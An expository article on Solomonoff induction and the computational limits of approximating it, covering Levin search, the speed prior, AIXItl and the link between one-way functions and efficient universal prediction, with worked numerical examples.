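# Model search without brute force: how practical learners choose models, compared with Solomonoff induction

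## Solomonoff induction: weighting every program

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical theory of prediction. Given the beginning of a sequence of symbols, it takes every computer program whose output starts with those symbols, gives shorter programs more weight, and predicts the next symbol by a weighted vote. The American researcher Ray Solomonoff (1926–2009) published it in 1964. It became one of the founding ideas of algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in an object by the length of the shortest program that produces it. If a computable process generated the data, the predictions approach the best possible ones, and their total error has an upper limit that depends on the length of the shortest description of that process.

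No machine can carry out the method, because the sum over all programs is incomputable. Practical systems, from file compressors to neural networks, consider fewer models, use shortcuts to search for them, or do both. Solomonoff still proposed the ideal as a "gold standard" for such systems, and many researchers use it that way. Others doubt that it offers practitioners any guidance. Sterkenburg (2026) argues in *Solomonoff Induction* that the advice to approximate it amounts to little more than including as many hypotheses as possible.

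### Prediction and inductive bias

In *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, Solomonoff (1964) treated induction as extrapolating one very long sequence of symbols that contains all the information the predictor may use. Most other learning problems can be written this way. For instance, to predict whether a new mushroom is edible, the sequence would list a description of each known mushroom followed by its label, then end with the new mushroom's description, so that the next symbol to predict is its label.

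The data alone never determine the answer. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give an example in arithmetic modulo 19, where numbers wrap round to 0 after 18. An unknown function sends 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and the learner must predict where it sends 0. The function f(x) = x fits all three observations and gives 0. The function f(x) = x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 also fits all three, but gives 9. In total, 19¹⁶ functions fit, about 288 quintillion, and equally many of them give each possible answer. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one model to another when both fit the data. Without one, a learner can't do better than guess. Solomonoff proposed basing this bias on the lengths of programs.

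### Programs and Kolmogorov complexity

A program here is a finite string of bits that a fixed universal computer runs. The computer reads its input from one tape, uses a second for working, and writes its output on a third, where it cannot erase anything. "Universal" means that it can imitate every other machine of this kind. Each machine has a fixed prefix, and if the universal computer reads that prefix followed by a program for the machine, it prints what the machine would have printed.

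The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. A million repetitions of 01 have low complexity because a program needs only the pattern and the number of repeats. Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but only 2ⁿ − 1 programs shorter than n bits, so at least one string of every length has no shorter program. By the same count, fewer than one string in 500 has a program ten or more bits shorter than the string. K(x) depends on the choice of universal computer, but for any two such computers, the values differ by at most a constant that is the same for all strings.

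Kolmogorov complexity is named after the Soviet mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, who discovered it independently of Solomonoff. Vitányi notes in *A General System for Machine Learning* that for Solomonoff it was a side product of his work on induction.

### The universal prior

Solomonoff induction weights each program by the chance of producing it with fair coin tosses. If the universal computer is fed a stream of tosses in place of a program, the chance that the stream begins with a particular program of L bits is 2⁻ᴸ, so each extra bit halves a program's weight. This weighting is called the universal prior. In statistics, a prior is the weight a hypothesis has before any data arrive.

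Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, reach the same weights from an assumption that doesn't appear to favor short programs. They treat all 2ᴺ strings of some large length N as equally likely programs. A program that needs only L bits ignores any bits after them, so the 2ᴺ⁻ᴸ strings that begin with it all behave identically. Their combined share is 2ᴺ⁻ᴸ / 2ᴺ = 2⁻ᴸ, which is larger for short programs because there are more ways to pad them to length N.

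The universal probability of a string x is then the chance that the computer, running on coin tosses, prints something that begins with x:

M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p), over all minimal programs p whose output begins with x.

A program is minimal for x if removing its last bit would stop it from printing x. The condition keeps padded copies of one program from entering the sum twice. To predict, divide. The probability that the next bit is b, after the bits x, is

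M(xb) / M(x),

which is the share of the surviving weight that belongs to programs whose next printed bit is b.

M can predict noisy data even though every program in the sum is deterministic. For a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, some short piece of code converts fair coin tosses into tosses with that bias. The programs that start with this code and continue with arbitrary bits together have the same weight as the code alone, and nine-tenths of that weight belongs to programs that output heads on the next toss. Rathmanner and Hutter report that, in general, summing over deterministic programs gives the same result, up to a constant factor, as averaging over random sources with weights that decrease as the sources become more complex.

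Some programs print x and then run forever without printing another bit. They count towards M(x) but not towards M(x0) or M(x1), so M(x0) + M(x1) is less than M(x). A function with this shortfall is called a semimeasure; a probability measure would have equality. In *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction* (2008), Solomonoff rescales the two next-bit probabilities so that they add up to 1, and finds that this can give a much smaller bound on the total error.

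In the 1964 paper, Solomonoff set out four models of induction, gave heuristic arguments that the last three were equivalent, and warned that the paper contained few rigorous results. Leonid Levin gave the rigorous version in a 1971 dissertation written under Kolmogorov and translated into English as *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach to Probability Theory and Information Theory* (Levin, 2010). A measure is universal in a class if it gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that any other measure in the class gives it. The class of computable probability measures has no universal member, but it gains one if it also admits processes that may stop producing output. Levin accepted the leak in probability that these processes cause because admitting them makes a universal member possible. The proof uses the prefix trick again, putting a string that names a process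 in front of the coin tosses that the process turns into output. The universal machine reads the name and then imitates the process, so its probability for x is at least the chance of tossing that name times the probability the process gives to x.

### Two programs for eight bits

Take the data 01010101. Program A, 10 bits long, prints 01 over and over for ever. Program B, 18 bits long, holds the eight observed bits as a list, prints them, and then prints zeros for ever. (The two lengths are made up for the illustration. That B should be longer is not, since B has to carry the data around inside it.)

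Program A starts with weight 2⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, and program B with 2⁻¹⁸, or 1 in 262,144. Both print the eight bits with certainty, so the posterior odds (the odds after seeing the data) equal the prior odds of 2⁸ to 1, or 256 to 1, in favour of alternation.

Both programs print 0 as their ninth bit, so that bit doesn't change their relative weights either. They differ at the tenth, where A prints 1 and B prints 0. If these were the only programs, the predicted probability of a 1 would be 256/257, about 99.6 per cent. A 1 then arrives and rules out B. The nearest replacement is a program that stores ten bits instead of eight. It is 20 bits long, so A outweighs it by 1,024 to 1. A memorising program has to get longer with each observation, while "alternate for ever" stays at 10 bits. If the tenth bit had been a 0, it would have ruled out A, and the predictions would have followed B.

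The real sum contains infinitely many other programs, including one that stores the eight bits and then prints ones, so some doubt always remains. In simple cases, we can work out how much. After n ones in a row, most of the probability of a break comes from programs that print exactly n ones and then a 0. Such a program has to specify n, which takes K(n) bits. Rathmanner and Hutter give the probability of a break as 2^(−K(n)), up to a constant factor. For most n, that is very roughly 1/n. But K(n) dips at round numbers, so M assigns a higher probability to a break after 1,000,000 ones than to a break after 982,093, though both probabilities are tiny.

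### What the average guarantees

The argument for weighting every program rests on a short inequality, which requires a way to score predictions. Under log loss, a predictor that gave probability p to what then happened has a loss of log(1/p). With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. A probability of one half gives a loss of 1 bit, and the 1/257 that the two-program example gave to a tenth bit of 0 would give a loss of just over 8 bits. Because the step-by-step probabilities multiply, the losses over a whole sequence x add up to log(1/μ(x)), where μ(x) is the probability the predictor μ gave to the entire sequence. The regret of one predictor against another is its total loss minus the other's.

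A mixture is a prediction made by averaging many models, each by its weight. Give the models μ₁, μ₂, μ₃ and so on the positive weights w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on, with a sum of at most 1, and let ξ(x) be the weighted sum of all the μⱼ(x). Then for every member μᵢ and every sequence x:

1. ξ(x) ≥ wᵢ μᵢ(x), since the other terms of the sum can't be negative.
2. log(1/ξ(x)) ≤ log(1/μᵢ(x)) + log(1/wᵢ), on taking logarithms and changing sign.
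3. The regret of ξ against μᵢ is therefore at most log(1/wᵢ).

The bound holds for any sequence x, even one that an adversary chooses bit by bit with full knowledge of the mixture. It also does not depend on the length of x. The mixture's total loss exceeds that of a model with weight 2⁻¹⁸ by at most 18 bits, whether they predict a hundred symbols or a hundred million.

With the universal prior for weights, the regret against any computable predictor μ is at most about K(μ) bits, where K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that computes the predictor's probabilities. In this sense, as Vitányi writes, a single universal distribution can stand in for any computable prior with almost the same predictions. The guarantee is relative, so if every computable predictor does badly on some sequence, M may do badly too. K(μ) can also be large. If a predictor's shortest program is a billion bits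 long, the bound allows a billion bits of extra loss, so it gives no protection on a short data set.

### Convergence on computable sources

Suppose now that the data do have a computable source, a process μ that draws each bit with probabilities some program could calculate. The regret bound then turns into a statement about accuracy. For a single bit, if the true probability of a 1 is q and the predicted one is p, the expected extra log loss (in natural logarithms) is at least 2(p − q)². Add this up over the sequence. The left side becomes the expected regret, which is at most about K(μ) ln 2, and so the expected total of the squared errors (p − q)² is at most about

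½ K(μ) ln 2.

Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the total expected squared error stays below a fixed limit, however long the data. The expected squared error at position n must therefore be below 1/n for all but a vanishing fraction of positions. For a source with a 1,000-bit description, the limit is about 347, so the predicted probability can be off by more than 0.1 at most about 34,700 times on average, in a sequence of any length.

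Errors are simpler to count when the sequence has no randomness. Each time M gives the true next bit a probability of one half or less, its log loss grows by at least 1 bit, and its total log loss is at most about K bits. The number of such errors is therefore at most of order K. *Monotone Conditional Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* derives this result by the same kind of argument.

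The theorem does not assume that the future resembles the past. Solomonoff imagines a system that has answered questions about algebra until its errors are small and then gets questions about linguistics. It will do badly for a while, and the bound allows for this because a source that covers both subjects has a longer description than one that covers algebra alone. Future errors depend on how much of the source can already be inferred from the data. Rathmanner and Hutter give the example of a sequence that repeats one image with a complexity of about a million bits. The bound on total error is proportional to that complexity. Once the image has appeared, the rest of the sequence needs only the instruction to copy it, so the bound on future errors drops to a small constant. This bound depends on the conditional complexity K(μ|x), the length of the shortest program for the source μ when the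 computer can also read the data so far, x.

The predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability 1, which allows exceptions on individual sequences. *Predictions and algorithmic statistics for infinite sequence* (2020) describes one. For some choice of universal semimeasure, there is a computable source and a sequence that passes every computable test of randomness for that source, yet the predictions do not converge on that sequence. The source has probability zero of producing such a sequence, so the exception is mainly of mathematical interest.

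### The weights and the search

Solomonoff induction gives a program of L bits a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, which favors shorter programs, and it finds models by looking at every program. Practical learners change both the preference and the search procedure, and the two changes have different consequences.

The regret bound holds for any positive weights, and a model's weight w enters it only through log(1/w). Halving a model's weight therefore loosens the guarantee relative to that model by one bit. A learner that considers only straight lines, or only some fixed family of networks, gives every other model zero weight, and the bound no longer gives a guarantee relative to those models.

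The effect of changing the search is harder to quantify. If a learner examines every program, the weights alone determine its prediction, but if it stops early, the prediction also depends on the order of the search. In the eight-bit example, a learner that tries programs in order of length finds the 10-bit alternator before the 18-bit list. A learner that starts from a stored copy of the data and makes small edits to it may find the list first and stop there, because the list fits the data perfectly. It would then predict a 0 where the first learner predicts a 1. The two learners could have the same official weights and still have different inductive biases because they search differently.

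Solomonoff acknowledged in 2008 that nobody can know whether a given program has the greatest weight, so the practical task is to find programs with as much total weight as possible in the time available. Ebtekar and colleagues note that a learner with unlimited resources can commit to the universal prior at the outset and calculate from there, whereas a bounded learner keeps finding candidates it had not considered, so its bias accumulates over time.

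Neural networks are the most widely used bounded learners. A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that determine which function it computes. These are unrelated to the weights of a mixture. A loss, often log loss, measures how badly the network's outputs match a set of examples. Gradient descent repeatedly computes which small change to all the weights would lower the loss fastest and takes a short step in that direction. Training error is the error on the examples used for fitting, and test error is the error on fresh examples from the same source. A network generalises if it does well on fresh examples. It overfits if its test error is much higher than its training error, and underfits if even its training error is high. A network that memorised its examples, as program B memorised eight bits, would have zero training error, but its test error could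 be anything.

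## Why the exhaustive sum cannot be computed, and what universal search costs

Solomonoff induction cannot be carried out for two reasons. First, no algorithm can compute the sum over all programs, because some programs run forever and no procedure can identify all of them. Second, even if every program stopped promptly, there would be too many to run, because the number of candidates doubles with each extra bit of length.

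### Approximation from below

To calculate M(01010101), we need to know which programs eventually print 01010101. A program that has run for a million steps and printed only 0101 may print the rest on the next step, or it may never print anything again. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can settle such questions for every program. For example, no checker can always tell whether a program will stop, because we could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts, which would make the checker wrong.

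We can still approach M(x) from below by running all programs in rotation, a few more steps each round, and adding a program's weight to a running total when it prints x. The total never falls, and it converges to M(x). A function that a computer can approach in this way is called approximable from below.

We cannot put a useful error bar on the total. Programs that have neither printed x nor contradicted it might still add to it, and those that loop silently for ever stay undecided however long we wait. Suppose that 1 per cent of all coin-toss inputs send the computer into a silent loop, and that the totals so far are 0.0009 for x followed by a 1 and 0.0001 for x followed by a 0. The best guess for the probability that a 1 comes next is 90 per cent. But the undecided weight is at least 0.01, more than the two totals together, and we cannot rule out that all of it belongs to one side. The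 true prediction could therefore be anywhere between 8 and 99 per cent.

The exhaustive sum cannot be computed because of the leak in probability. Levin (2026), in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories*, a paper first published in 1984, notes that any measure without the leak is fully computable if it can be approximated from below. Without the leak, the probabilities of all strings of a given length add up to 1, so once the running totals add up to 0.999, each of them is within 0.001 of its final value.

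### Putnam's diagonal argument

Perhaps a cleverer algorithm could match M's success without summing over programs. The philosopher Hilary Putnam ruled this out in 1963, in a critique of Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a formal logic of induction. Putnam's own proof was somewhat involved, but Sterkenburg gives a short one:

1. Take any computable predictor, and run it before any data arrive to get its probabilities for the first bit.
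2. Write down a bit to which it gives a probability of one half or less. At least one of 0 and 1 must qualify.
3. Run the predictor on the bits written so far, again write down a bit that it gives one half or less, and continue for ever.

The resulting sequence is computable because the predictor is. The program that generates the sequence predicts it perfectly, but the predictor has a log loss of at least 1 bit on every symbol, so its regret relative to that program grows without limit.

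Laplace's rule of succession, for instance, estimates the probability of a 1 as (number of ones + 1) / (number of bits + 2). The estimate starts at one half, so we may write a 1. It then rises to two thirds, so we write a 0, which brings it back to one half. Repeating these steps gives 101010 and so on. The rule fails to predict this simple alternation because it uses only the frequencies of the bits.

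The sequence that defeats a computable predictor is never much more complex than the predictor. Its program is the predictor's code plus a short loop that picks the less likely bit at each step, and it takes little longer to run than the predictor. On any computable sequence, M gives the true next bit a probability of one half or less only about K times, where K is the length of the sequence's shortest program. If M were computable, the same loop would produce a computable sequence on which this happened at every bit, so M cannot be computable.

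M's predictions cannot even be approximated from below, as Sterkenburg proves with another diagonal construction. Each prediction is a ratio, which can rise or fall even as its numerator and denominator both rise. If we could approximate the probability of a 1 from below, we could compute a sequence by writing ones until the approximation passes one half, then writing a 0, and repeating. The approximation must pass one half each time because M learns any sequence that ends in ones forever. M should also learn the sequence we built, since it is computable, but it would give a 1 a probability above one half before every 0, and so be wrong infinitely often.

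Solomonoff's predictions are still limit computable, meaning that successive approximations converge to the right prediction, though a later one may be worse than an earlier one. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves this for M with its probabilities rescaled to add up to 1. AIXI, an agent that chooses actions to maximise its expected reward under the universal prior, is not limit computable by default.

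Anyone using such approximations would have to decide when to stop refining them and predict. Sterkenburg points out that if a computable rule makes this decision, the whole procedure is a computable predictor, so it fails on some computable sequence. If no computable rule makes the decision, the procedure is no more usable than M.

### Levin search

In 1973 Levin published a search method that avoids the halting problem by limiting how long each program runs in each phase. In phase i, the search runs every program p of at most i bits from the start for 2^(i − |p|) steps, where |p| is the program's length in bits. Phase 10 gives a 10-bit program one step, a 9-bit program two steps and a 3-bit program 128. Phase 11 doubles these limits and adds 11-bit programs. The search checks each output against the data and stops at the first program that reproduces them.

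Suppose some program p prints the data in t steps. With base-2 logarithms, the cost of reaching it follows in three steps:

1. The program succeeds in the first phase i for which 2^(i − |p|) ≥ t. This i is less than |p| + log t + 1.
2. Phase i takes at most 2^i steps in total. No program is the beginning of another, so the fractions 2^(−|p|) add up to at most 1.
3. Phases 1 to i together take fewer than 2^(i+1) steps, which is less than 4 · 2^|p| · t.

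The constant 4 grows somewhat when one machine has to simulate all the programs, and the time t must also include checking the output. Hutter (2002) stresses in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* that Levin search is effective only where checking is fast.

Kt(x) is the smallest value of |p| + log t over all programs p that print x, where |p| is the program's length in bits and t is its running time. It is a form of time-bounded complexity. Doubling the running time adds as much to the sum as one more bit of length. Levin search finishes within a constant times 2^Kt(x) steps.

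This order of search has its own inductive bias. For the data 01010101 again, suppose that the 10-bit alternating program needs 32 steps to print them and the 18-bit stored list needs 16. The search finds the alternating program in phase 15 and would have reached the list in phase 22. It would not reach a 12-bit program that needed a million steps until phase 32, ten phases after the list, even though that program is six bits shorter. The search also returns only one program, whereas Solomonoff induction averages over all the programs that fit the data.

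Levin shows that searching in order of Kt is the fastest method, up to a constant factor, for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Any other algorithm A is a program of some fixed length |A|. Levin search runs A along with all other programs, so on every instance the search takes at most about 4 · 2^|A| times as long as A. Theorists treat this factor as a constant because it doesn't grow with the instance, but for a 1,000-bit algorithm it is about 10^301.

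### The cost of finding a 74.5-bit program

Rule 30 is a cellular automaton, a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1 and all update together. A cell becomes 1 if exactly one of two conditions holds: its left neighbour is 1, or at least one of the cell itself and its right neighbour is 1. If the row starts with a single 1, the successive values of that cell are 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and so on, with no visible pattern. *The program is still there* (Silva, 2026) reports a program for the first 500 values of this centre column. Silva's system fitted 375 of the values and correctly predicted the other 125. The program updates a 512-bit word with a few bitwise operations and reads one of its bits. Its length in Silva's code is 74.5 bits, less than ten characters of ordinary text.

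There are 2^74.5 candidates at that length, or about 2.7 × 10^22. Trying them all at a billion a second would take about 850,000 years.

The figure of 850,000 years allows only one step per candidate. Levin's bound also multiplies by t, and a program needs at least 375 steps to print 375 values one at a time, so the bound is more than 300 million years. A search that dropped each candidate at its first wrong bit would come closer to the lower figure. A million such machines would cut 850,000 years to about ten months, but a program only 20 bits longer would cancel the gain.

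Silva's system found the Rule 30 program within a ten-minute limit on one Apple M2 computer by using built-in knowledge of how programs are structured instead of trying every program.

### Hutter's algorithm and AIXItl

In Levin search, the factor 2^|p| multiplies the running time. Hutter found a way to turn it into a cost that the algorithm pays once, for problems with an exact formal specification. The input is any program that defines the function we want to compute, however slow. Three processes then run side by side:

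- One process, with 10 per cent of the computing time, goes through all possible proofs in a formal system. It collects proofs that some program p computes the same function within some time bound t_p.
- Another, also with 10 per cent, works out what these time bounds come to for the current input x.
- The remaining 80 per cent goes to running the program with the lowest bound so far, with a step limit that doubles after each failed attempt.

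For every program p with such a proof, the total time is at most

5 · t_p(x) + d · (time to compute t_p(x)) + c,

where d and c depend on p but not on x. The 5 comes from the third process: doubling the limits wastes at most a factor of 4, and a process with 80 per cent of the machine takes 1.25 times as long. Hutter's example is matrix multiplication. Nobody knows whether some algorithm multiplies two n × n matrices in about n² log n steps. If one exists and has a proof of its speed, Hutter's algorithm already matches it to within a factor of 5 on large enough matrices.

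"Large enough" can mean extremely large, because the constants c and d are so big. The constant c contains the factor 2^(length of the proof), because the first process may have to go through every shorter proof before it reaches the right one. For a proof of 1,000 bits, c exceeds 10^300 steps. The constant d also grows exponentially with the lengths of the program and its time bound. Hutter calls the bounds on both constants "tremendous".

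The algorithm also does not help choose a model. It can speed up a predictor someone has already defined, but "continue this sequence correctly" is not a formal specification, because the data don't determine the continuation. Hutter says that the theorem does not help with poorly specified problems.

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter uses a similar proof search to build AIXItl, a computable relative of AIXI. AIXItl considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per decision. Each program proposes an action and estimates the future reward. Before it starts, AIXItl checks whether each string of a chosen length is a proof that some program never overestimates its reward, and keeps only the programs with such a proof. At each decision, it runs all the programs it kept and takes the action with the highest estimate.

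AIXItl does at least as well as any program within these limits, but only when programs are ranked by the rewards they predict for themselves and can justify. A program that acts brilliantly but can't justify a high estimate ranks low. The number of preparation steps grows exponentially with the length of the proofs, and each decision then takes of the order of 2^l · t steps. With l = 75, one decision could take over a million years at a billion steps a second, even if t were a single step. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) concludes that brute-force versions of AIXI are mainly of theoretical interest, because they need very rapidly growing computing power for linear gains in intelligence.

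### The speed prior

In 2002, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a prior that accounts for running time. Under his speed prior, a program p of length |p| that prints the data in t steps contributes about 2^(−2|p|) / t. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) studies this prior and introduces a variant in which the contribution is 2^(−|p|) / t.

Dividing by the running time t lets us bound the error of an approximation, which we can't do for M. A program that has run for a long time can add only a little to the sum, so we don't need to know whether it will ever stop. If we calculate Schmidhuber's prior by running Levin's phases, the weight still missing after k phases is at most 2^(−k).

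The predictions get only slightly worse. The inequality that bounds the regret of any mixture also limits the variant's total log loss to |p| + log t bits on a sequence that p prints in t steps. For a program that takes a million steps, this bound is only about 20 bits higher than the bound for M. If the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the sequence's length n, log t grows at most in proportion to log n, and so does the number of errors. Filan and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for random sources whose probabilities are quick to estimate. For Schmidhuber's original, which penalises length twice, they could prove it only for sequences without randomness.

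The double penalty makes the sum faster to compute. For n bits of data, Schmidhuber's prior may be as small as about 2^(−2n), so a good approximation takes about 2n phases and a number of steps exponential in n. In the variant, the weight missing after k phases falls only about as fast as 1/k, so the number of phases can be exponential in n and the number of steps doubly exponential.

Neither prior can be computed in polynomial time, that is, in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of n. The proof adds a time limit to Putnam's argument. If a polynomial-time algorithm could approximate the prior, another could generate a sequence by always writing the bit that the prior makes less likely. The prior would have to predict this sequence with few errors, yet it would be wrong at almost every step.

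Schmidhuber's prior can be computed in polynomial time on sequences that some program prints in polynomial time. But the time bound Filan and colleagues derive contains the factor 2^(2|p|), where |p| is the program's length in bits. For a 74.5-bit program, this factor is 2^149, or about 7 × 10^44.

### Limits on length and time

The sum becomes computable if we fix a maximum program length L and a maximum running time T. Only finitely many programs then qualify, and every run ends by step T, so we can add up the weights directly. The regret bound still holds relative to every predictor within these limits.

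By Putnam's argument, some computable sequence still defeats the bounded predictor. But computing each bit of that sequence requires running the whole bounded sum, which takes up to about 2^(L+1) · T steps, while the sum includes only programs that finish within T steps. Most people who want to predict real data can accept failing on a source that slow.

The limit on length, L, is much more restrictive. An exhaustive search takes polynomial time if L grows only like the logarithm of the amount of data, because the number of programs is then polynomial too. Filan and colleagues describe a predictor of this kind that Vladimir Vovk constructed in 1989, with both limits fixed in advance. But the base-2 logarithm of a billion is only about 30, and an L of 1,000 bytes allows about 10^2,408 programs.

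In practice, then, the main obstacle is the amount of computation required. All these figures are for methods that try every candidate, so they don't rule out a cleverer general method that could find short, fast programs with little computation. Silva proves that no such method exists if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert.

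## Whether efficient general prediction is possible at all

Whether a faster method could replace exhaustive search depends on an open problem in cryptography. If secure encryption is possible, no fast algorithm can predict every sequence that a short, fast program generates. Otherwise, a form of general prediction becomes feasible.

"Fast" here means polynomial time, with random choices allowed. The time-bounded complexity K^t(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x within t steps. (Levin's Kt(x) has no fixed time limit.) An exhaustive search always finds K^t(x) but takes time exponential in the length of x, even though checking each candidate program takes at most t steps.

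### Pseudorandom data

A function f is one-way if it is quick to compute but every fast algorithm, given f(x) for a random input x, has only a negligible chance of finding an input that f maps to f(x). Multiplying two large primes is a candidate, since nobody has published a fast way to recover the primes from their product on an ordinary computer. *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Liu and Pass, 2020) also lists candidates based on discrete logarithms and lattice problems.

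A pseudorandom generator is a fast program that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a longer string that no fast test can distinguish from coin tosses. Cryptographers can build one from any one-way function, and pseudorandom generators exist only if one-way functions do.

Suppose a pseudorandom generator has 4,000 bits of code and stretches a 1,000-bit seed into a million bits. The code and seed together form a 5,000-bit program for the output, so Solomonoff induction's total log loss on the output is at most about 5,000 bits. Suppose also that some fast predictor guessed 51 per cent of the output bits correctly. We could then test any string by running the predictor along it and counting the correct guesses. We would expect 500,000 on a million coin tosses, give or take about 500, but about 510,000 on the generator's output. This would be a fast way to distinguish the output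 from coin tosses, which the definition of a pseudorandom generator rules out. Every fast predictor must therefore do about as badly as guessing, with a log loss close to a million bits.

Putnam's sequence defeats only the predictor it was built against, and computing it takes slightly longer than running that predictor. The output of a pseudorandom generator defeats all polynomial-time predictors, including those that run for much longer than the generator.

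Andrew Yao proved the converse in 1982, that any fast test for pseudorandomness can be turned into a predictor. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026) use this result throughout their survey, *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*. Suppose a test accepts the generator's ℓ-bit output more often than it accepts coin tosses, by a margin of ε. If we replace the output bits with coin tosses one at a time, starting from the end, the test's acceptance rate falls by a total of ε, an average of ε/ℓ per replacement. On average, then, the test accepts more often when the next bit is the true one, and we can use this difference to guess the bit with a success rate of at least ½ + ε/(2ℓ).

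With unlimited computing time, a sequence is compressible to the same degree that it is predictable. *One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* (Nandakumar, Pulari and colleagues, 2024) shows that this fails for fast computation if one-way functions exist. The paper compares two measures of the information per bit in an infinite sequence. The first is the length of the shortest fast programs that output the sequence's opening stretches, divided by the number of bits in those stretches. The second is how unfavorable the odds can become before every fast betting strategy stops making unlimited profits. Both measures run from 0 to 1, and for some sequences the gap between them is as close to 1 as we like. Such a sequence has very short, fast descriptions, yet no fast betting strategy can make unlimited profits on it except at nearly fair odds.

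### Extrapolation and inversion

In 1990, Russell Impagliazzo and Leonid Levin proved that universal extrapolation is possible exactly when one-way functions do not exist. Extrapolating a program that turns random bits into a sequence means reading the beginning of a sequence and sampling a continuation with the probabilities that the program would give it. Universal extrapolation means that every fast program of this kind has a fast extrapolator.

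Pseudorandom generators give half of the proof, since nobody can extrapolate their output. For the other half, suppose that we can invert every fast function. Consider the function that takes a program's random bits and returns the first part of its output. We invert this function to find random bits that would have produced the data so far, then run the program on those bits to see what comes next. To get the right probabilities, we need to choose randomly among all the inputs that fit, but an ordinary inverter might always return the same one. Impagliazzo and Michael Luby showed in 1989 that if every fast function can be inverted, then every fast function can also be inverted with a nearly uniform choice among the possible inputs.

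Liu and Pass proved that one-way functions exist exactly when K^t, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string within time t, is "mildly hard on average". This means that for some polynomial p, every fast algorithm gets K^t wrong on at least a fraction 1/p(n) of n-bit strings, for all large enough n. The equivalence holds for every polynomial time limit t(n) of at least (1 + ε)n, where ε is any positive constant.

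Liu and Pass show that hardness of K^t gives a one-way function by constructing one. Its input is a number ℓ and a string slightly longer than n bits. It runs the first ℓ bits of the string as a program for t steps, then returns ℓ and the program's output. Anyone who could invert this function could find K^t(z) by trying ℓ = 1, 2, 3 and so on until the inversion finds an input that produces (ℓ, z). That input would also contain a shortest program for z. So for typical strings, finding a shortest program is no harder than finding its length.

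For the other direction, an algorithm that always computed K^t would break every pseudorandom generator, because the generator's outputs have short, fast programs and almost all random strings do not. But an algorithm that is right on 99.9 per cent of strings could be wrong on every pseudorandom one, since those are rare. Liu and Pass therefore build a generator that adds only about log n bits to its seed and keeps nearly all the seed's randomness. It has so many outputs that the algorithm cannot be wrong on nearly all of them.

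Answering "n" for every n-bit string estimates K^t to within d log n bits on all but about one string in n^d. Liu and Pass show that any fast algorithm that does slightly better could break one-way functions. The hard part is recognising the few strings that have short programs.

### Smallest programs for labelled examples

These results depend on cryptographic assumptions, but choosing a smallest program for a set of labelled examples is hard under a weaker assumption. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for everything in NP. Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, proves that learning efficient programs is NP-hard, using reductions that make random choices. If NP contains any problem that fast randomised algorithms can't solve, no fast algorithm can always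 find a smallest efficient program that fits a given set of examples.

Ker-I Ko raised the question around 1990 and showed why it was difficult. Many proofs in complexity theory still work if we give every algorithm the same extra subroutine. Ko showed that no proof of this kind could establish the result, and Hirahara later proved it with a different kind of argument.

The theorem concerns the hardest sets of examples. A learner also doesn't usually need a smallest program, since one ten times longer might predict just as well. Hirahara's result comes fairly close to covering learners that may return larger programs, but doesn't cover them. No one knows whether computing K^t for a single string is NP-hard.

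### Whether one-way functions exist

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would also show that P ≠ NP, where P is the class of problems that fast algorithms can solve, because P = NP would make every fast function easy to invert. The question was still open on 28 November 2026, when *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) described speculation about unpublished AI results. *AI’s assault on the impossible* (Ya Libnan, 2026), a reprint of the same article, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had published competing proofs on a related problem earlier that week.

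Even a proof that P ≠ NP would not settle whether efficient general prediction is possible. NP problems could be hard only on rare inputs, which would make them useless for encryption, or they could be hard on typical inputs and still not yield a one-way function.

In early December, the US National Security Agency urged organisations to upgrade their encryption after AI companies privately disclosed weaknesses in current systems. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, quotes the Wall Street Journal's report, which adds that government agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. A weakness in one system can eliminate a candidate one-way function, but universal extrapolation would be possible only if every candidate failed.

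### Five learning tasks

Prediction of sequences is the most demanding of five tasks that Goldberg and colleagues compare. Three of the tasks involve Boolean circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates. A circuit of moderate size can carry out any fast computation on inputs of a fixed length. From the hardest task to the easiest, they are:

- **Extrapolation.** Read the beginning of a sequence from an unknown random program of at most s bits that runs for at most t steps, and sample the next block with nearly the right probabilities.
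- **Distribution learning.** From independent samples of an unknown source with the same limits, build a program that generates new samples with nearly the same probabilities.
- **Agnostic learning.** From labelled examples, find a rule that predicts labels almost as well as the best circuit of a given size, even if no circuit fits perfectly.
- **PAC learning with queries.** Find a nearly correct rule when some circuit of the given size fits perfectly, with permission to ask for the labels of chosen inputs. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".
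- **Heuristic learning.** From random examples only, predict labels slightly better than chance, on average over labelling rules that a fast program picks at random.

The survey's version of extrapolation is stricter than Impagliazzo and Levin's. They allow a separate extrapolator for each program, whereas in the survey's version one algorithm must work for every source within the limits without being given the source's identity.

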